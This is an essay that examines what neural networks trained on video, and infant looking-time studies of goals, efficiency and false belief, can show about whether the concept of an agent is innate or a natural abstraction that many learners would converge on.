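# What Machine Learning of the Concept of an Agent Shows About Innateness and Natural Abstractions

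## The question and the ideas it rests on

An agent, here, is anything whose behaviour one can predict well by treating it as pursuing goals in light of its situation. Human infants treat some moving things as agents, expecting them to have goals and to pursue them by efficient routes. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether this ability is learned or innate. Machine learning provides a new kind of evidence, because researchers can train an artificial learner from scratch and then give it the tests that psychologists give to babies.

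In one such test, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023, *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*) showed 11-month-olds short silent cartoons of a plain shape, without eyes or limbs, moving around a grid. The shape went to the same one of two objects eight times, while the objects stayed in roughly the same places. Then the objects swapped places. In one ending, the shape took a new path to its usual object. In the second, it took its usual path, which now led to the other object. The babies looked longer at the second ending. The difference was modest (p = .040 in a first group of babies, p = .049 in a larger second one), but it agreed with earlier infant studies.

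Psychologists call this kind of test "violation of expectation". They infer what a baby expected from how long it looks when something else happens. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, designed the cartoons for both babies and machines, and made the surprising ending look more like the earlier scenes. A baby who had only got used to movement towards the left should therefore have looked longer at the other ending.

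Suppose that a network trained only to predict what comes next in a video does the same: its prediction error is larger when the shape goes to the passed-over object. This is still partly hypothetical, because the three networks that Stojnić and colleagues tried all failed this test. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, did find that a different type of network, a video transformer, came closer to the infants across the benchmark. If a network did pass, people would be tempted to draw two conclusions.

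One possible conclusion is that the expectation need not be innate, because if a general-purpose network can learn it from video, so can a baby. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) drew a similar conclusion about physical objects in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. Their network, V-JEPA, picked out the physically impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs on one benchmark (66 and 62 per cent on two harder ones), and a version trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance. They took these results to challenge the idea that knowledge of objects has to be hardwired. Buckner, in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, argues more broadly that the achievements of deep learning vindicate a moderate empiricism.

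The other conclusion is that any good learner would find the concept "agent". The network has no body, parents or evolutionary past. If it still learns to sort the world into agents and other things, perhaps that is because the division exists in the world itself.

Either conclusion could be true. Neither follows from the experiment alone, and seeing why takes a few ideas from philosophy and machine learning.

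### Nativism and empiricism

Nativism is the view that some concepts, or domain-specific systems for forming them, are built into the mind rather than learned. Empiricism is the view that people build such concepts from experience, using general-purpose learning mechanisms. Hardly anyone now thinks that babies start as blank slates. Colombo (2017) points out in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* that both sides accept that learning requires some innate structure. They disagree about how much there is and what kind. Empiricists posit as little as possible, and prefer mechanisms that work on any subject matter, as pattern recognition does. Nativists add mechanisms or bodies of knowledge that serve only one subject, such as language, faces or other people's minds. The difference is one of degree, and someone can be a nativist about agents and an empiricist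 about numbers.

In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) call what is in dispute the acquisition base, meaning all the unlearned psychological structures that make it possible to learn concepts. On their account, a nativist need not claim that babies have innate concepts, because a nativist acquisition base can include attentional biases. This matters for the concept of an agent because, according to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*, babies only a couple of days old turn towards simple shapes that seem to move by themselves. A baby who started with that bias and learned everything else about agents would be a mixed case, and nativists could fairly count it as partial support for their view.

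The best-known nativist proposal here is core knowledge, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory that infants start with a handful of evolved systems, each for one kind of thing. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, lists six: objects, places, number, forms, agents and social beings. One argument for these systems is evolutionary. Learning takes time, and a creature that is slow to learn something vital may die first. Another is that the expectations appear early, before (nativists argue) a baby could have had the experience needed to learn them. This second argument has limits, since an 11-month-old has already spent most of a year watching people reach for things. An earlier entry under the same title, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012), concedes that the infant studies on goals do not prove innateness,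 since babies might somehow learn from very early experience, but argues that they shift the burden of explanation onto the empiricist.

Colombo distinguishes three senses of "innate": that psychology cannot explain how the trait was acquired, that the trait develops in the same way across different environments, and that natural selection explains it. A trait can be innate in one sense but not another. People and chickens both tend to assume that light comes from above. Chickens raised in cages lit from below kept the assumption, which suggests rigidity, while human adults shift theirs after some practice with shapes they can touch. Below, "innate" means unlearned unless another sense is noted.

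### Prediction and bias

In training by prediction, an engineer hides part of a recording from a network, the network guesses the hidden part, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal connections so that the next guess will be closer. This repeats a very large number of times. The recordings have no labels, so nobody tells the network which shapes on the screen are agents. V-JEPA trains this way, but it guesses a description of the missing part of a video instead of the pixels. An encoder turns the video into a more compact numerical description, and a second network, the predictor, makes the guess. The two train together, so V-JEPA also learns which features of a video to keep in the description.

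The network can be tested without further training. Researchers play it a clip, compare its predictions with what happens, and call the difference "surprise". *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, gives a standard score, the fraction of video pairs in which average surprise is lower for the possible clip than for the impossible one. Stojnić and colleagues instead used the error on the single frame where it was largest. Researchers compare the network's surprise with a baby's looking time, which is itself an indirect measure.

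Prediction alone does not settle what a learner takes from its data. Go back to the shape and its eight trips, and say that it always went to a ball on the left. One hypothesis is that it wants the ball. Another is that it goes left. Both fit all eight trips equally well. Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how well each predicted the data. Here that ratio is 1, so

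P(ball | eight trips) / P(left | eight trips) = P(ball) / P(left).

Someone who thought "ball" four times as likely as "left" before the eight trips will still think so afterwards. The learner can infer from the trips that the shape is consistent, but must rely on their prior to judge what it is consistent about.

In machine learning, a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation to another when the data fit both, as they do here. Every learner has some inductive bias. A network's comes from its wiring, the quantity that training minimises and the procedure used to minimise it. So when a baby looks longer at the passed-over object, the test reveals a bias towards objects over places, but not where that bias came from. The baby might have started with it or acquired it from months of watching hands reach for cups. Colombo makes the general point that nativists and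 empiricists can both accept that a mind has priors, but disagree about whether those priors are unlearned and whether they are specific to one subject.

### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a modern version of the idea that the world itself might lead learners to certain concepts. A metal gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do requires only one number, the gear's angle. Generalising from such cases, Wentworth's post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that for most physical systems, a short summary carries all the information that matters far away from the system; that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use; and that a wide variety of learners will come to use roughly the same ones. Wentworth presents this as a conjecture that needs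 testing. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) is an interview about his plan to use natural abstractions to understand agency. If "agent" is natural in this sense, it is a summary of a person or an animal (its goals and the obstacles to them) that almost anything trying to predict them would end up using. A parochial concept, by contrast, is one that a learner uses because of its own needs, history or culture, and that other learners in the same world could do without.

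### Three separate questions

The argument about agents contains three questions that people often treat as one: how human infants come to have the concept, how this particular model came to have it, and whether the world is such that a wide range of learners would arrive at it. Psychologists answer the first by finding out what babies expect and what they could have seen by that age. Answering the second requires examining the model's training data and design. Answering the third requires studying many dissimilar learners or proving a theorem.

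In the body of their paper, Garrido and colleagues conclude that deep learning systems can do without core knowledge, which is a claim about models. But their abstract challenges core knowledge in general terms, so a reader will naturally take the challenge to be about babies.

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist out of sight. V-JEPA learned something like it from video, but this doesn't show that animals learn it too. Newly hatched chicks seem to have it without being taught. In experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry, chicks spent their first day with a single object and never saw anything hidden. When the object disappeared on the second day, they searched behind the correct screen.

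Setting the question about infants against the question about the world gives four combinations, and all of them are coherent.

| | Natural | Parochial |
|---|---|---|
| **Innate in humans** | Evolution built in "agent", and learners without that ancestry would reach it anyway. Compare: a persisting solid object, if Spelke is right. | Evolution built in "agent" as a habit of one social species, and other good predictors would divide up behaviour differently. Compare: those parts of "justice" that rest on human social instincts. |
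| **Learned by humans** | Babies work out "agent" by watching, and so would almost any learner with similar data. Compare: snow. | Babies take "agent" over from the people who raise them, and a learner outside human company would not form it. Compare: owning the air above one's land. |

Several of the comparisons come from the discussion beneath Wentworth's post, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Wentworth gave the example of snow, a concept that people on an island near the equator may never form. A "natural" concept is therefore one that minds with the relevant experience will tend to settle on, even if other minds lack it. Another contributor brought up land, because American law once gave landowners everything above their plots without limit, then changed when aeroplanes made that inconvenient. "Justice" came from a commenter who expected human instincts to depend on an evolutionary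 history that could easily have gone differently.

The top left cell deserves the most attention because the two tempting conclusions together make it easy to overlook. Cain, following Spelke, finds it plausible that evolution would build in knowledge of whatever has stayed constant in the world and matters to survival. Predators and rivals with goals fit that description well. So evidence that "agent" is natural is not evidence that babies learn it, and may even be slight evidence that they don't. It is only slight because evolution has less reason to build in a concept that is quick and safe to learn. The older encyclopedia entry adds that innate knowledge is also shaped by experience, though the experience is that of ancestors, which makes the rows slightly less distinct. If so, evolution is one more learner, and an innate human concept of agents would itself be evidence that different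 kinds of learners converge on it.

The distinction between natural and unnatural concepts is also not sharp. A commenter in the same discussion observed that when influential agents use an unnatural concept, it becomes useful for predicting things far away, and Wentworth agreed. For example, property law is a human invention, but knowing it helps predict where fences are.

### What stands in the way

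The first of three complications is that humans make the training data. Another commenter noted that a network trained on photographs with English captions can reduce its error by learning the concepts of English speakers, whether or not those concepts are natural. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite as evidence of convergence that networks contain concepts people can recognise, and that different networks resemble one another internally. We would expect both findings if the concepts are natural, but also if the networks had all learned from human writing and pictures. Video is less obviously affected than text, but people choose what to film, and they mostly film people doing things on purpose.

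The second complication is the biases built into the network. The models that Stojnić and colleagues tested used a design intended for theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Each model reduced the eight opening scenes to one set of numbers representing the agent's character, and used it to predict the ending. If such a model had passed, it would have been unclear how much of the concept its designers had already built in. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) goes further and explicitly builds in a theory of mind, so its results are evidence about whether such a theory is useful, but almost no evidence about whether a learner could do without one.

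The third is that a failed test can have more than one explanation. The networks of Stojnić and colleagues failed the test with the swapped objects, but the babies in the same study showed no reliable difference in looking time on four of the six tasks. In one of those four, a shape kept fetching a key to remove a barrier that no longer blocked its way, and the babies did not look longer at this than when the shape went straight to the goal. The researchers suggested that the babies had never handled such a key and could not tell what it did. That explanation is reasonable, and a network may also fail for lack of relevant experience, so a nativist cannot safely conclude from its failure that the missing ingredient is innate.

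## What infants expect of agents

Adults who take something for an agent expect it to move under its own power, prefer some things to others, take sensible routes, and act on what it has seen even when it is mistaken. A learner could acquire any one of these expectations without the rest. Psychologists test them separately and report that they appear at very different ages.

| Part of the concept | What the observer expects | Typical test | Youngest age reported |
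|---|---|---|---|
| Cues of animacy | Nothing definite yet: things that move by themselves attract attention | Show two moving objects and record which one the baby watches | First days of life |
| Goals directed at objects | A hand that went for the bear will go for the bear again | Swap the toys | 5 to 6 months for hands, 3 months with training or clearer evidence |
| Efficient action | An agent takes the cheapest route open to it | Remove or lower an obstacle | 3 months for some reaches, 6 months for animated characters |
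| What the agent can see | A choice reveals a preference only if the agent could see both options | Hide one object from the actor | 6 months, perhaps 3 |
| False belief | An agent looks for a thing where it last saw it | Move the thing while the agent is away | 13 to 18 months in tests without words, about 3½ years on the traditional view |

### Cues of animacy

Newborns' interest in shapes that seem to move by themselves is narrow. Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2021), in *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*, showed pairs of moving objects to 48 babies who were on average less than two days old. One object kept a steady speed, and the other changed speed with nothing touching it. When the second object suddenly sped up and then slowed down, 11 of 13 babies preferred it, and their looks at it averaged 3.5 seconds, against 2.4 for the steady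 one. Other babies saw an object that only sped up, only slowed down, or slowed down before speeding up, and they showed no preference. Each group had only about a dozen babies, so those null results are weak evidence. But adults also find speeding up and then slowing down an especially lifelike combination, and newly hatched chicks share the newborns' preference.

A baby with this preference looks in a useful direction but need not predict what the object will do. Some psychologists think the preference is part of an innate system for recognising agents. Others think babies learn the link between self-propelled motion and living things as they learn any other regularity. Di Giorgio and colleagues consider their results compatible with an intermediate view, that an inborn sensitivity to a few kinds of motion starts this learning.

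### Reaching for an object

Expectations about the goals of human hands appear some months later. In an experiment published by the psychologist Amanda Woodward in 1998, babies watched an actor repeatedly reach for one of two toys until the babies lost interest. Woodward then switched the toys' positions. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor reached along the old path to the other toy than when she reached along a new path to the old toy. They did not do this when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy. Six-month-olds showed the same pattern as nine-month-olds, and five-month-olds showed a weaker version. The swapped-objects cartoon in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark is based on this experiment.

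Three-month-olds look equally long at both endings. They also cannot yet pick things up, which led Woodward, Jessica Sommerville and others to suggest that babies learn about goals from their own actions. Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham (2005) gave 3-month-olds "sticky mittens", whose Velcro let them pick up soft toys by batting at them. After a few minutes of practice, the babies looked longer when an actor reached for a new toy, but untrained babies did not. Gerson and Woodward (2014), in *Learning from their own actions*, compared 30 babies who acted for themselves with 30 who only watched, and found that acting had a greater effect than watching.

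Babies generalize from this training in a strange way, however. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, point out that trained babies attribute goals only to a person who wears the same mittens and touches the same toys, which is too narrow if they have just learned what a goal is. In another study, trained babies also expected a hand to go straight to its object once a barrier had gone, although they had not practised with barriers. They should not have generalized this far if they had known nothing about action before the training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mittens only simplified the scene. It is hard to see how a hand lifts a ball, because that depends on grip and weight, but when a toy sticks to a mitten on contact, the touch obviously makes it move.

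In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) object on more philosophical grounds that if babies get only sensations of light, sound and motion from their own movements, it is unclear how they come to understand their own goals, let alone use them to understand other people's. They propose that 3-month-olds already take reaching to have a goal but don't know whether that goal is a toy or a place. In Woodward's test, the actor always reaches for the same toy in the same place, so these babies would not know which to expect after the toys swap places. The researchers therefore varied what the babies saw before the swap.

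| What the actor did before the test | Babies | Looking at contact with a different object | Looking at contact in a different place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached for one object in one place | 20 | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Reached for one object in two places | 24 | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Reached to one place for two objects | 24 | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| Reached to one place for two objects, then used a new arm path in the test | 24 | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |
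| Let the back of a hand fall on one object in two places, while looking away | 24 | 11.4 s | 11.6 s |

The babies learned whichever goal the evidence supported, after at most 14 reaches. The objects changed colour whenever the actor touched them, so babies tracking only what set off the change should have reacted to the limp hand as they did to the reaching one, but they did not. Still, the actor's gaze, the control of his arm and the side of his hand all changed together, so nobody knows which of them the babies relied on. The setting also differed, because the babies who saw the ambiguous reaches watched in the laboratory and the others watched at home on video calls.

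The review *When shapes are more than shapes* describes how three-month-olds who had watched a self-propelled box move persistently towards a cone took more interest when it approached a new object instead. This result is even harder to explain by the babies' own reaching, because they have no experience of moving as a box does. *Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) reviews two decades of work on babies who cannot yet reach, and reports that they succeed after mittens training and, under some conditions, without it. Action experience seems to help, but babies don't strictly need it. These findings don't rule out learning by watching, even at 3 months.

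### Taking the shortest route

György Gergely and colleagues (1995) devised the classic test of whether babies expect agents to be efficient. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the rectangle. The babies looked longer when the small circle made its usual jump than when it went straight across, even though the straight path was new. Babies who had first seen the same jumps with the rectangle out of the way, where jumping was unnecessary, did not look longer at the jump. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports that 9-month-olds formed the same expectation, even when the researchers removed every sign that the circle was alive.

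Other explanations of these results credit babies with less understanding. A baby might know only that things go straight when nothing is in the way. Or the baby might have learned during the experiment that this circle is efficient, or merely that it jumps about as high as whatever is in front of it. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) reports three experiments designed to exclude these possibilities, with 20 babies in each.

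In the first, a red ball with a face jumped over barriers of different heights, clearing each by a similar margin. Then it came to a much lower barrier and made either a low jump, which the babies had not seen before, or a high one, which they had. The babies looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds and at the low one for 11.4 (p = .005). Both paths were curved, so a rule about straight lines cannot explain the difference. When the barriers stood beyond the goal and no jump was needed, the looking times were 11.2 and 12.8 seconds. That difference was not reliable, so a liking for high jumps does not explain the first result.

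The third experiment provides the strongest evidence. Babies first saw the ball jump for no reason, and then saw a low barrier in its way for the first time. They still looked longer at the high jump (12.5 seconds against 10.2, p = .009). They could not have learned this expectation from the ball, because all its earlier jumps were unnecessary. Liu and Spelke conclude that 6-month-olds hold an "overhypothesis", a general assumption about each new agent. This assumption may concern only the length of the path, since the experiments did not test whether babies consider effort. They also did not show how babies acquired the assumption in their first six months.

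Liu, Brooks and Spelke studied this question in 152 three-month-olds. The babies watched an actor reach over a barrier to a ball. With the barrier gone, she then reached for the ball either directly or in a roundabout way. When she wore a glove and picked the ball up, babies looked about equally at both reaches. When her hand was bare, they looked slightly longer at the roundabout reach (9.7 seconds against 8.0, p = .043). The difference was much clearer when the ball lit up at her touch (15.4 seconds against 12.4, and 12.2 against 7.8 in a preregistered replication). When her fingers stopped two centimetres short and the ball lit up half a second later, the preference disappeared in both experiments.

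So babies who cannot yet grasp anything already distinguish wasted from necessary movement, if they can see what the movement achieves. But they may have noticed only that something had gone missing from the hand's path, without expecting efficiency. The researchers also leave open whether the understanding develops before birth or from three months of watching people.

### Seeing, believing and helping

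An agent acts on the situation as it perceives it. Luo and Johnson (2009) tested whether 6-month-olds take this into account. When an actor reached for one object without having seen a second one, the babies did not expect her to keep choosing the first once both were in view. They evidently did not treat the earlier reach as a choice. Woo and colleagues cite evidence that 3-month-olds are similarly sensitive to what an agent has seen.

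False beliefs are harder to account for, because the observer has to predict an action that doesn't fit where things really are. Psychologists long believed that children managed this at about three and a half, but Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) reported it at 15 months, using looking time. An actor put a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy moved to the other box while she was away. The toddlers looked longer when she came back and reached for the box that really held the toy. *When shapes are more than shapes* lists a similar result at 13 months with an animated caterpillar, and one at 18 months in which toddlers helped a mistaken adult by guiding him to the right box. Attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed success, and the age remains in dispute.

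The best-known failure to replicate concerns helping. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies a character struggling up a hill, a second character that pushed it up and a third that pushed it down. Babies of 6 and 10 months more often reached for the helper. The ManyBabies consortium (2024), a network of infant laboratories that run the same study together, repeated the test in 37 laboratories, with a final sample of 567 babies. Of those who watched the helper and the hinderer, about 49 per cent chose the helper, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

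That result is evidence against an early preference for helpers. It is weaker evidence about whether infants understand goals, because a baby could understand that the climber wants to get up the hill and have no preference about who helps. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, infants did not distinguish a character who reduced another's effort from one who made similar movements to no purpose. Yet infants who saw the same animations did attribute a goal to the character in need of help.

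Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge offers one explanation. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) describes core systems as automatic and unconscious, lying between perception and explicit belief, and still at work in adults. Spelke proposes that one system represents agents as things that act on the world to bring about results, and another represents social beings as things that share experiences with one another. On her account, young infants cannot combine the two, so they do not understand that a person who hands over a cup, or shows what it is for, is acting on an object and engaging with someone at the same time. Babies grasp this only from about 10 months, she argues, by taking part in a community of people who talk to them.

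Critics reply that signs of combination appear much earlier, such as expectations about fair sharing at 4 months. They also ask how the first speakers managed without a language to learn from, and how animals that feed their young understand what they are doing. Young infants may fail to understand helping scenes only because so much happens in them. If Spelke is right, though, the concept of an agent in the sense used here is unlearned, while each child learns the richer concept of a social agent through other people's language. The question of whether "the" concept is innate would then have no single answer.

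### Working back from actions to goals

Many researchers describe these abilities with a model called inverse planning. The observer has a rough idea of how agents plan, and runs it backwards to find the goal that best explains what an agent did. Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior. The middle term comes from the assumption that agents prefer cheap actions. For actions that would all achieve the goal,

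P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost),

where β measures how strongly the agent avoids unnecessary cost. If β is 0, the agent picks routes at random. If it is very large, the agent always takes the cheapest.

Suppose that, once the rectangle is gone, Gergely's circle needs 6 units of effort to take the straight path and 10 to jump. With β = 1, the straight path is more likely by a factor of exp(−6) / exp(−10) = exp(4), or about 55. The observer should expect a jump on roughly one trip in 56, and be surprised to see one, however many times the circle jumped before. The rectangle blocked the straight path during those earlier jumps, so they were efficient and give the observer no reason to expect more now.

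An observer can also use the same numbers in reverse, to infer a goal from an action. If the circle jumps anyway, the observer should look for another goal that would make jumping worthwhile. If jumping took less effort than the alternative for that other goal, by the same margin, then seeing the jump raises the odds of that goal relative to the original one by a factor of 55.

The effort an agent makes to reach a goal can also show how much it wants that goal. Someone who eats a nearby apple and leaves a distant banana may prefer apples, or may like both and be unwilling to cross the room. Crossing the room for the banana would be clearer evidence of what they want. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, found that babies reason in a similar way. When an agent reached two goals equally often but made more effort to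 reach one of them, 10-month-olds expected it to prefer that one. The result held whether the extra effort came from a higher obstacle, a wider one or a steeper slope.

In the test with the swapped objects, what an observer expects depends mostly on the prior. As with the ball on the left, eight visits to object A at place 1 do not shift the odds between "wants A" and "goes to place 1". An observer who began at 4 to 1 in favour of the object therefore thinks it 80 per cent likely that the agent will follow A to its new place. After the same visits, an observer who began at 4 to 1 in favour of the place expects the agent to return to place 1, and one who began at even odds has no expectation either way.

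Even odds between "wants A" and "goes to place 1" would explain why the 3-month-olds in Woo and colleagues' ambiguous experiment looked at each ending for 22.0 seconds. The model also explains why moving the object helped so much. Suppose agents go where they mean to nine times in ten. Each time A is at place 2 and the agent goes there, the odds of "wants A" over "goes to place 1" are multiplied by 9. Two such trips take an observer from even odds to 81 to 1.

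Woodward thinks older babies get their prior in favour of objects from their own reaching. Woo and colleagues, who include Spelke, think babies probably learn from experience that reaches are usually for objects, much as they learn that walking is usually to places. This is a considerable concession from the nativist side. If babies do learn that walking is usually to places, that may partly explain why the 11-month-olds' preference in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark was so slight, since its shape travels around instead of reaching.

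Woo and colleagues do ascribe to very young infants the more abstract idea that actions have goals of some kind. In the model's terms, the dispute is therefore about both the prior probabilities and whether the observer starts with a list of possible goals to assign them to. Even a nativist can accept that the probabilities come from experience. The list is harder to learn that way, because an observer who never considers goals has no hypothesis about them that eight visits, or even eight thousand, could confirm.

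### What passing the tests shows

Long looks alone are poor evidence that an infant has a concept. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months and found that babies respond both to what looks new and to what is new in meaning. The better experiments set these two kinds of novelty against each other, as Liu and Spelke did by making the inefficient jump the one that looked familiar.

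Even a baby who passes a well-controlled test may not be thinking about minds. Csibra and Gergely illustrate this with two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" is teleological, meaning that it justifies the action by its outcome, given the obstacles. "Because it wanted to be on the other side" is mentalistic, because it mentions a desire. Csibra and Gergely argue that babies start with teleological explanations. To predict what the jumping circle will do, a baby needs to represent the action, the place where it ends and the rectangle in between, which are all visible, but doesn't need to suppose that the circle wants or believes anything.

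The teleological and mentalistic readings differ when the agent is mistaken, as when someone looks for a toy in an empty box. A purely teleological observer considers only where the toy really is and so cannot explain the search, while a mentalistic observer can see it as reasonable given what the person believes. This is why the disputed false-belief results matter so much, and why the earlier successes with hands and circles do not show that babies have a theory of mind.

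Luo and Johnson's result does not settle whether infants read minds. Babies who discount a choice made in ignorance seem to be tracking what the actor knows, but they could also be treating a blocked line of sight as one more physical fact about the scene, like a wall. Csibra and Gergely acknowledged that their own findings do not exclude mind-reading either, and suggested testing autistic children, who often have difficulty with tests of belief. If teleological reasoning is only an abbreviated form of mind-reading, these children should also fail the jumping-circle test. Csibra and Gergely predicted that they would pass, but nobody had yet run the study.

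A purely teleological baby, who predicts behaviour from goals and circumstances without attributing beliefs, would still have the concept of an agent as defined here. A baby who had only noticed that hands go back to bears would lack the concept but could still pass Woodward's test. We can tell the two babies apart by how far their expectations extend. The 6-month-olds who expected efficiency from a ball that had only ever moved inefficiently were applying something more general than a memory of what that ball had done.

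## What a successful learner would show about innateness

Whether a network's success shows that babies learn what they know about agents depends on which part of the nativist argument it answers.

Noam Chomsky made that argument famous for grammar, under the name "poverty of the stimulus". Children end up knowing things about their language that, he claimed, the sentences they hear could not have taught them, so part of the knowledge must come from the child. Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, breaks the argument into premises. For agents they become:

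1. By a certain age, infants have some expectation about agents.
2. Up to that age they have had only a certain stock of experience, which fits other expectations equally well.
3. No general-purpose learner could get from that experience to that expectation.
4. Whatever infants have in addition to general-purpose learning is specific to agents.

The first three imply that infants have some unlearned help. Nativists also need the fourth, because that help might be useful for everything.

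Critics can reject any of these. The ManyBabies result, for example, weakened the case that babies prefer helpers, and if they don't, there is no preference to explain. Buckner thinks developmental psychology has had so much trouble replicating its findings that nativists should wait before insisting on particular parts of core knowledge.

The premise about experience is true but does little to support nativism, because any finite experience fits countless expectations. The nativist has to show that no general-purpose bias would favour the right expectation, which is hard to do for agents. Babies see people walk round a table, and then walk straight across the room once the table has gone. A learner trained only to predict where people go next would make fewer mistakes if it took obstacles into account. The nativist argument looks stronger for 3-month-olds, who have seen less. Dupre adds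 that evidence counts only if the child can attend to it and process it, and that one child who succeeds without adequate evidence is enough for the argument, even if most children have plenty.

The claim that the extra help is specific to agents needs a separate argument. For example, a preference for simple descriptions might lead a learner to expect direct paths, but it would be just as useful for learning about falling stones. A baby born with this preference would have innate help that isn't specific to agents.

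A network's success is evidence only against the third premise, that no general-purpose learner could learn the concept of an agent. It is not evidence about what babies expect or have seen. It counts against that premise only if the network learned the same thing as the baby, from data no better than the baby's and with no more built in.

### What has to match

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, worked out these conditions for language. They call something an advantage if a learner who has it is more likely to acquire the target than a similar learner who lacks it. Some advantages belong to the learner, such as a built-in bias, and others to its surroundings, such as more data. To find out whether humans need a particular advantage, researchers take it away from a model and see whether the model still succeeds. Suppose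 it does, and suppose also that

advantages of the model ⊆ advantages of the infant,

which means that the infant has every advantage the model has. Then the infant could have succeeded without the missing advantage too.

So the model does not have to resemble a baby, and it can have fewer advantages in learning. If a network learned about agents even though it had no body and nobody smiled at it or handed it things, its success would be even stronger evidence that the concept need not be innate.

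This reasoning assumes that extra advantages never make learning harder. Dupre doubts this in a supplement to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*. More information means more hypotheses to choose between, and children seem to ignore much of the information they have. A baby at a family dinner gets sounds, touches and a shifting view of several people at once. A network that watches a simple clip of a hand reaching for a cup gets less information but may have an easier problem.

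The amount of data is the easiest to match. One version of V-JEPA learned something about objects from 128 hours of video, and a baby awake for ten hours a day sees that much in 13 days. The content of the data is harder to match, because people choose what to film. Built-in structure is harder still, because a network's design can favour some conclusions without anyone intending it. Warstadt and Bowman also count working memory and numerical precision among the advantages of language models, and these matter for learning the concept of an agent as well. A network may be able to keep every frame of the shape's eight trips, which no baby can do.

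The network must also have learned the same thing as the baby. Poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments are about what people know, but tests measure only behavior. A network could pass a version of the jumping-circle test by learning that shapes rise about as high as whatever is in front of them. Careful controls rule out some of these shortcuts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other methods that researchers use on language models. In probing, they train a second model to predict some property from the network's internal activity. In an intervention, they alter that activity and see whether the network's output changes to match. With the cartoons, researchers could look for an internal record of which object the shape is trying to reach, change it from the ball to the other object, and check whether the network now predicts that the shape will go to the other object. If it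 did, that would be good evidence that the network represents a goal and uses it to predict what the shape will do.

### Learnable and learned

If a model meets all these conditions, a general-purpose learner can acquire the expectation from the infant's experience, and the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument fails for that expectation. But the expectation may still be innate. As Warstadt and Bowman point out, an animal born with crucial knowledge is better off than one that has to acquire it, so evolution may build in things that the animal could have learned.

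Suppose a chick needs three days to learn which moving things to follow, and on each of those days it has a one in ten chance of dying because it doesn't yet know. Then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, of chicks die before they have learned. Natural selection would favour a chick that hatches with the knowledge and so avoids this risk, unless the innate wiring had serious drawbacks or the right things to follow differed from place to place.

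We can also estimate how far a model's success should change someone's mind. Take a person who starts at 50 per cent on whether an expectation is innate. If it is, she is sure that babies will have it by six months. If it isn't, she gives them a 20 per cent chance of having picked it up by then. She now learns that 6-month-olds do have it. Her probability that it is innate rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83 per cent.

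Then a well-matched model learns the expectation, and she raises the 20 per cent to 90. The same calculation now gives 53 per cent. The model's success removes nearly all the support that the babies' early success gave to nativism, but that only returns her roughly to where she began, with no positive reason to think that babies learn the expectation. For that she would need evidence about the babies themselves, such as a finding that those with less experience lack it.

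### What chicks know when they hatch

Researchers can raise chicks in the dark to see what the chicks know without experience, which they cannot do with babies. Chicks walk within hours of hatching and soon become attached to a suitable moving object, a process called imprinting.

Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested 765 chicks that had hatched in total darkness. They put each chick in a runway with a screen at either end and gave it six minutes to approach either one. Each screen showed an animation of 13 moving dots. In one animation the dots marked the joints of a walking hen. In others they rotated together like a solid object or moved at random. The chicks spent more time near the walking hen animation than near the others.

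The chicks did not, however, prefer the hen to a "scrambled" one, in which every dot kept its own movement but started from the wrong place. To people, this looks like a creature they can't identify. The chicks also liked a walking cat as much as the hen, even though cats are predators. Vallortigara and colleagues concluded that chicks approach any motion in which some points stay a fixed distance apart, like two points on the same limb, while the distance between others changes. Each comparison involved 95 or 100 chicks, so this evidence is much firmer than that from the newborn studies.

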